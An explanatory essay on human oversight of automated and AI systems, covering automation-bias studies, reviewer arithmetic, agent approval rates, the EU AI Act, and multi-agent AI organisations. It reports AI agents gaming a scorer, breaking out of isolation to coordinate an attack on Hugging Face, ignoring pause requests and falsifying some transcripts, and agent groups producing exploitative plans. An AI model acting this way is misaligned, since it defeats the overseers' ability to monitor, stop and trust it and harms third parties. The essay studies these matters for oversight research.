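*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is more relevant to ordinary teams. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator watches for long periods and handles the emergencies that the engineers could not automate.

Bainbridge noted that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't use, so they are out of practice when they have to take over. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

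Air France flight 447 fits this description closely. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that height. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover from it, and all 228 people on board died.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish discussed this accident in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its makers.

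In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

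Having a person in the car gave the courts somebody to punish but did not keep the car under control. The driver was clearly at fault, so the blame was not entirely misplaced, but the US accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent drivers from becoming complacent.

### How often do people accept wrong answers?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there are signs that it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot else to think about.

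Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. They made the first ten ratings correct to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
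|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI system was fictitious, and the researchers deliberately gave it a high error rate, 30 per cent in those 40 cases. The figures show that even experts can follow a suggestion that contradicts the image, but not how many mistakes get through in a hospital. In a smaller experiment on autism, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong.

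Explanations are a common remedy but often fail to help. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on written cases with X-rays. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the image it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes from this that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

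Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin diseases. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

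| | A citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors relied on the citations rather than simply obeying the model. This usually led them to the right answer, but it misled them when a wrong answer seemed to have a good source. However, the doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the model, so some may have seen support because they already found its answer convincing. The two groups in the bottom row are also small.

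Automation bias can look much rarer, depending on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice from an AI led them to give up a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. But the 560 include the cases in which the AI was right and so could not have misled them. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

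There is also some evidence that doctors in ordinary practice don't copy the machine wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not they had the chatbot's help. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

### Checking an answer one has already seen

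It is harder still to supervise a machine with more knowledge of the subject than the supervisor has. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after questioning the model. The model was right 75 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it directly. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers noticed more of its mistakes but were not significantly more accurate overall.

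In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They got about 74 per cent right, but would have got 75 per cent by accepting every answer. Their online research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones, including in the part of the experiment that paid a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants who found support for any part of an answer became more confident in all of it.

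Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They scored 73 per cent on average, and two did better than all 106 others. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first does harm. But the other participants spent 20 minutes checking the model's answers, far longer than most reviewers can spend on a decision, and still did no better than the model.

### A reviewer who changes almost nothing

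Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors but also overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 10 of the 20 errors and introduces an average of 9.8 new ones, so the total hardly changes.

If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct decisions she overturns, then

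error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if c / f is greater than (1 − e) / e, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong decision, and f is the chance of overturning a right one. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. This threshold rises as the AI improves, so the same reviewer becomes less useful.

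| AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.0 | 59.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 14.9 |

An error rate of 2 per cent is realistic for a good system in a narrow field. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, or 2.3 per cent. Pathologists who saw its answers were right in about 91 per cent of assessments, much more often than without its help but less often than the AI. They must therefore have rejected at least 340 of its correct answers, or nearly 7 per cent. The reviewer in the example is very careful by comparison.

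Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If each of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct decision, the reviewer in the example reduces the total harm by about 45 per cent. A hospital might sensibly keep her to prevent rare disasters, even if the number of errors stays the same.

It could also give her fewer cases. Suppose half of the 20 errors are among the 100 decisions the AI is least certain about. If the reviewer checks only those, at the same rates as before, she corrects five errors and introduces 0.9, leaving 15.9. That is better than checking everything and takes a tenth of the work. But nobody reviews the mistakes the AI makes confidently.

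### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out many small actions in a row, and one person can supervise only a limited number of agents (the fan-out). Claude Code traditionally asked its user's permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

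Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Still, Bainbridge would have predicted the decline over a session.

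Users were much more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of these rejections probably reflected taste rather than errors in the plans. But the contrast suggests that people may have more control when they make a few important decisions than when they approve every step.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, looked at how supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News adds that this share exceeded 40 per cent among users who had completed 750 sessions. These users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

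More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision, because someone who approves each action can refuse it beforehand, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. The figures do suggest that experienced users keep watching after they stop approving each action. The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that human interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent was also improving, so it may have needed less correction.

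### What the law requires

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can also do harm, because a flawed algorithm looks more acceptable when an official has the last word. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the case.

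The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, the companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

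These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could appoint trained people with full authority to stop a system and still not know whether they would notice a mistake.

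### Will people keep control?

People who rely on a machine may gradually become worse at checking it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of those performed before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent of those performed afterwards, when the doctors were using AI for some other patients.

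The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. If the loss of skill is real, it would also weaken oversight. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee doctors, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias, though the sample was very small. Hospitals could ask doctors to do some examinations without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, but those patients would go without the machine's help.

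Using skilled supervisors also takes time and money, so competing companies have a reason to use fewer of them. Sometimes safety is another reason. Anthropic says its automatic check catches more dangerous commands than people do. If that is right, switching to this check made the agent safer but also left people with fewer decisions to make.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues applied a similar argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, they have less reason to do so. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, because those who refuse fall behind their competitors. This could happen without AI systems rebelling or deceiving anybody. People might still be able to switch off any particular machine, but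 depend on it too much to do so.

This argument is mostly theoretical. People could use their votes and property to protect themselves while they still have influence. Oil-rich countries are a rough test, because their governments need little tax from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build before they lose economic importance may protect them afterwards, though Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else.

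AI research may be an early case. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The exact figures are doubtful because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise this work, but the figures don't show how closely they check it or how often they change the result.

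Other evidence suggests that people don't give up control as soon as they can. Anthropic's February study, as reproduced by The Greek Courier, concluded that users allowed agents less freedom than the agents could handle. People also still intervened often in the work of OpenAI's research agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent acts, however capable it is. For example, a company could build a very capable agent that still asks permission before spending money or deleting data. That choice may put the company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same, but a rule that applied to all of them would reduce it.

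## Are groups of AI agents harder to control than mixed teams?

Groups of AI agents sometimes break rules that each agent would follow alone, and they can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. It is less clear whether adding people would make such a group easier to control, because researchers have mostly studied AI groups and mixed teams separately.

### A consultancy without people

An AI organisation is a group of AI agents, with no human members, that have different roles and communicate to work towards a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such organisations with single agents that use the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

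In 10 of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Managers, specialists and "interns" exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final text. The researchers based the tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies for harming the public.

One client was a bank that wanted to make its consumer lending 25 per cent more profitable within 18 months, using a strategy it could defend against accusations of predatory lending. It mentioned that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and minorities who extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to help exploit these borrowers and suggested fairer loans and financial education instead. An AI organisation proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators.

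Seven AI models from different providers graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. Ethics here means following the principles in Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The single agent's proposal got 2 for business value and 7 for ethics, while the organisation's got 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

Over the ten consultancy tasks, the organisations scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents. Refusals explain only about a fifth of this gap: single agents refused more often, and refusals got very high ethics marks, but without them the gap was still 2.27 points.

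Human raters also found the gap. They judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out, without knowing whether a single agent or an organisation had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so they may have exaggerated the difference somewhat. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much the raters would have disagreed.

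The business scores need more caution because the grading instructions penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that declined to exploit poor borrowers therefore lost business marks, and some of the organisations' greater "effectiveness" was willingness to do what the client asked. The organisations did more of what the client wanted and less of what Anthropic had trained the model to do.

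In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work among a software team of coding agents. The first was to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views while keeping misinformation below 5 per cent, though the researchers had given false articles higher view counts on average. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the organisations attracted more views and spent less on patients than single agents did, but they also recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis. The researchers measured these results by running the finished programs, so the scores don't depend on a grader's opinion.

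### How the rules got lost

Transcripts of the agents' work suggest that dividing up a task can hide its ethical side. An agent that only has to search the web or project next year's revenue may never consider whether the plan is fair, while a single agent has to think about the whole plan.

In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program minimised misinformation, but another agent wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent's program. This looks more like a bug than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for views, but it would have misinformed readers just as badly.

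Agents that objected had little effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those still taking part. Human organisations can also override people who object, as Morton Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. Some agents with ethical concerns added cautious wording to the harmful plan instead of refusing.

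The gap appeared in the software team even though its agents had to approve one another's work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the result. One approved a plan that maximised misinformation, even though the reviewer's own algorithm was more balanced. Shen and colleagues suspect that agents checked their own work less carefully because they assumed somebody else was responsible for ethics. They also state that simple forms of review did not close the gap, but they report no results comparing teams with and without reviewers.

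Reorganising the consultancy made little difference either. The researchers tried 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, including strict hierarchies and flat structures. The choice of model mattered much more:

- With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy fell from about 2.9 points to about 0.3. It nearly disappeared in the sepsis task but did not shrink in the news task.
- With Sonnet 4, the gap was about as large as with Opus 4.1.
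- With GPT-4.1, there was no general gap, because single agents had low ethics scores too.
- With GPT-5-mini, there was no general gap either, but its agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so the organisations barely functioned.

The organisations' business advantage in the consultancy also fell from 3.3 points to 0.4 with Opus 4.5. This supports the view that much of the advantage had come from proposals a single agent would not make. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The results are good evidence that a model can pass a safety test alone and fail it in a group, but they do not show that AI groups generally behave worse.

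### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents caused real damage. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the tests had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

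Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

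The agents divided the work. One of them sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task but might produce useful information for the others. They also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but the others continued without them. Another agent hesitated because its task did not include attacking Hugging Face. It went ahead after a second agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to "GO" and gave it six minutes.

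OpenAI staff had several chances to notice what was happening. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes an alarm in June, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison) describes the contacts between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
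| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made a shared service crash | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
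| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realised that its own agents were the attackers | It said so publicly the next day |

The main break-in began on 11 July, eight days before OpenAI began shutting down the tests. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. Hugging Face had noticed the attack earlier and cancelled the stolen credentials, but it could not switch off agents running on OpenAI's computers.

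OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was not monitoring these tests this way. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

A person in the group would have had to read about nine messages a minute, day and night, to keep up. But reading a small sample might have been enough, because the agents discussed the attack openly. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, mostly in small tests of whether they could. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

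The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI to analyse most of the material. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of what its staff knew comes mainly from the company.

### Patchwork AGI

Nobody designed the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work as a group. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a "patchwork AGI" might arise in a similar way, from many agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.

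For example, a group of agents might be able to write a good financial report even if none of them could do it alone. One could search for news and company filings, a second could extract the figures, a third could write code to analyse the trends, and a fourth could assign the work and combine the results. If enough agents could find and hire one another in this way, the network might eventually handle most tasks people can do. There might be no clear moment when this happened, so safety tests of individual agents could miss it.

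Tomašev and colleagues think this is plausible because AI skills are uneven and cheap specialists are often better value than one very capable model. The first reason has weakened somewhat. When they wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) includes a model that completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The second reason, cost, doesn't depend on what the best model can do.

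Networks of AI agents have been compared to firms and markets. A firm can act as a single agent, as List argues. In a market, people pursue their own goals, and prices coordinate them without anyone planning the result. AI agents could organise themselves either way, and would have some advantages over people. They can exchange information much faster, and one coordinator could deal with every member directly instead of going through layers of managers. A market of agents would probably be harder to control than a firm, because it has no management to give orders to.

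A patchwork AGI might also include people. Its agents could set the goals and hire people for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building. This would be a hybrid team by the definition used here, but the people would have almost no control.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: rules for the markets where agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The market rules would keep agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved connections, and a person would check their output before it affected the outside world. The layers help most if each catches problems the others miss.

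The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to isolate agents. OpenAI let them install software through one approved service, and they used that service to communicate and to reach the internet. Having a person check everything would create the same kind of bottleneck that software companies already have with code review.

### Three kinds of group compared

In their review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) point out that most research on networks has studied only people or only AI agents. Averaging the results from both isn't enough to predict how a mixed group will behave, because its members may treat one another differently. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. An organisation's rules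 can also give authority to a machine's output, which makes it harder for a member to disagree.

The table combines evidence from the whole comparison. "Measured" means somebody counted or tested it, sometimes in only one case. "Inferred" means it follows from historical cases, the law or how the systems work.

| | Group of people | Hybrid team | AI-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because members have to take turns talking (measured) | Faster, but limited by human checks (measured) | Very fast: about nine messages a minute for five days (measured) |
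| Shared errors (correlation between two members) | About 0.6 (measured) | About 0.3 (measured) | About 0.7 (measured) |
| Readability of reasoning | Only what members say or write down (inferred) | The AI's work leaves a log, but people's thoughts do not (inferred) | Extensive logs, about 7% of them partly falsified (measured) |
| Ability to refuse | Members can refuse, but managers may overrule them (inferred) | People can refuse, but only 14% rejected a dangerous command (measured) | Some agents refuse, but others continue without them (measured) |
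| Whom courts can punish | Members and the organisation (inferred) | The people and companies involved, but perhaps not those most at fault (inferred) | Only the people and companies behind it (inferred) |
| Ease of stopping | Often slow, even after members object (inferred) | Unknown | Easy for whoever runs the computers, once they notice (inferred) |
| Ease of copying | Hard, because new members need training (inferred) | Easy for the software, hard for the people (inferred) | Easy: OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (measured) |

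Only the figures for shared errors come from a single study that covered all three combinations. In that study, people and programs classified distorted photographs without conferring. In a team that talks, people may adopt the machine's mistakes, which could shrink the mixed pair's advantage.

Copying affects control because it lets a group easily replace members that refuse. If an accomplice refuses to take part in a crime, the people planning it have to find someone else who is willing, whereas the owner of an AI group can start another agent.

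Hemmatian and colleagues describe "human gatekeepers", people who stand between a group of AI agents and everyone else. A gatekeeper could stop a harmful plan even if no agent objected to it, but only if everything went through that person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a route their developers did not know about.

### Direct tests of control

A direct test would give the same AI the same tasks and permissions, once alone and once with a person. It would measure how often the system broke a rule and how reliably somebody could correct or stop it.

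*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) comes close to this design. An agent gets instructions that it can't carry out without breaking a written rule. For example, it has to shrink a collection of records, but can only make it small enough by deleting some that the company is legally required to keep. The agent works either alone or with a user who stays silent, agrees, leaves the decision to the agent, or asks for its reasons before allowing the next step. The user's messages contain no safety warnings or information about the task. Such an experiment can show how an agent responds to a question, but not how often real supervisors would ask one.

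Other comparisons change several things at once or don't measure control. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares an AI research system that needs human approval at certain stages with one that runs without it. It reports that the system with human approval did substantially better. But that system also used fixed statistical programs, while the other wrote its own code, so human approval may not explain the whole difference. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents did better with human help than alone, but those studies measured performance rather than control.

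*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports who caught the mistakes when a mixed team of one person and several AI agents ran three experiments. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' recorded errors, which exclude any that nobody noticed. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. So agents can review one another's technical work quite well, even though Shen's reviewers missed ethical problems.

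Such errors can be common even when the person feels in control. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

People can notice a problem with an AI and still fail to correct it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined reported incidents, including 81 in which the AI had relatively little autonomy. In 45 of these, control failed through the same channel people used to instruct the AI, and their attempts to redirect it also failed. Reported incidents leave out the times when a correction worked, so they can't show how often people lose control.

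Tests with larger groups are harder to run, because real people would have to supervise many agents for hours. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents software for watching and steering such groups, lists experiments with live human steering as future work.

Control from outside is even harder to test, because researchers can't recruit people to commit fraud with AI and see whether the police catch them. The evidence comes from real incidents, which differ in many ways. People directed the espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found the spies by looking for misuse of its product, while OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to its own tests. This difference in monitoring may have mattered more than whether the group included people.
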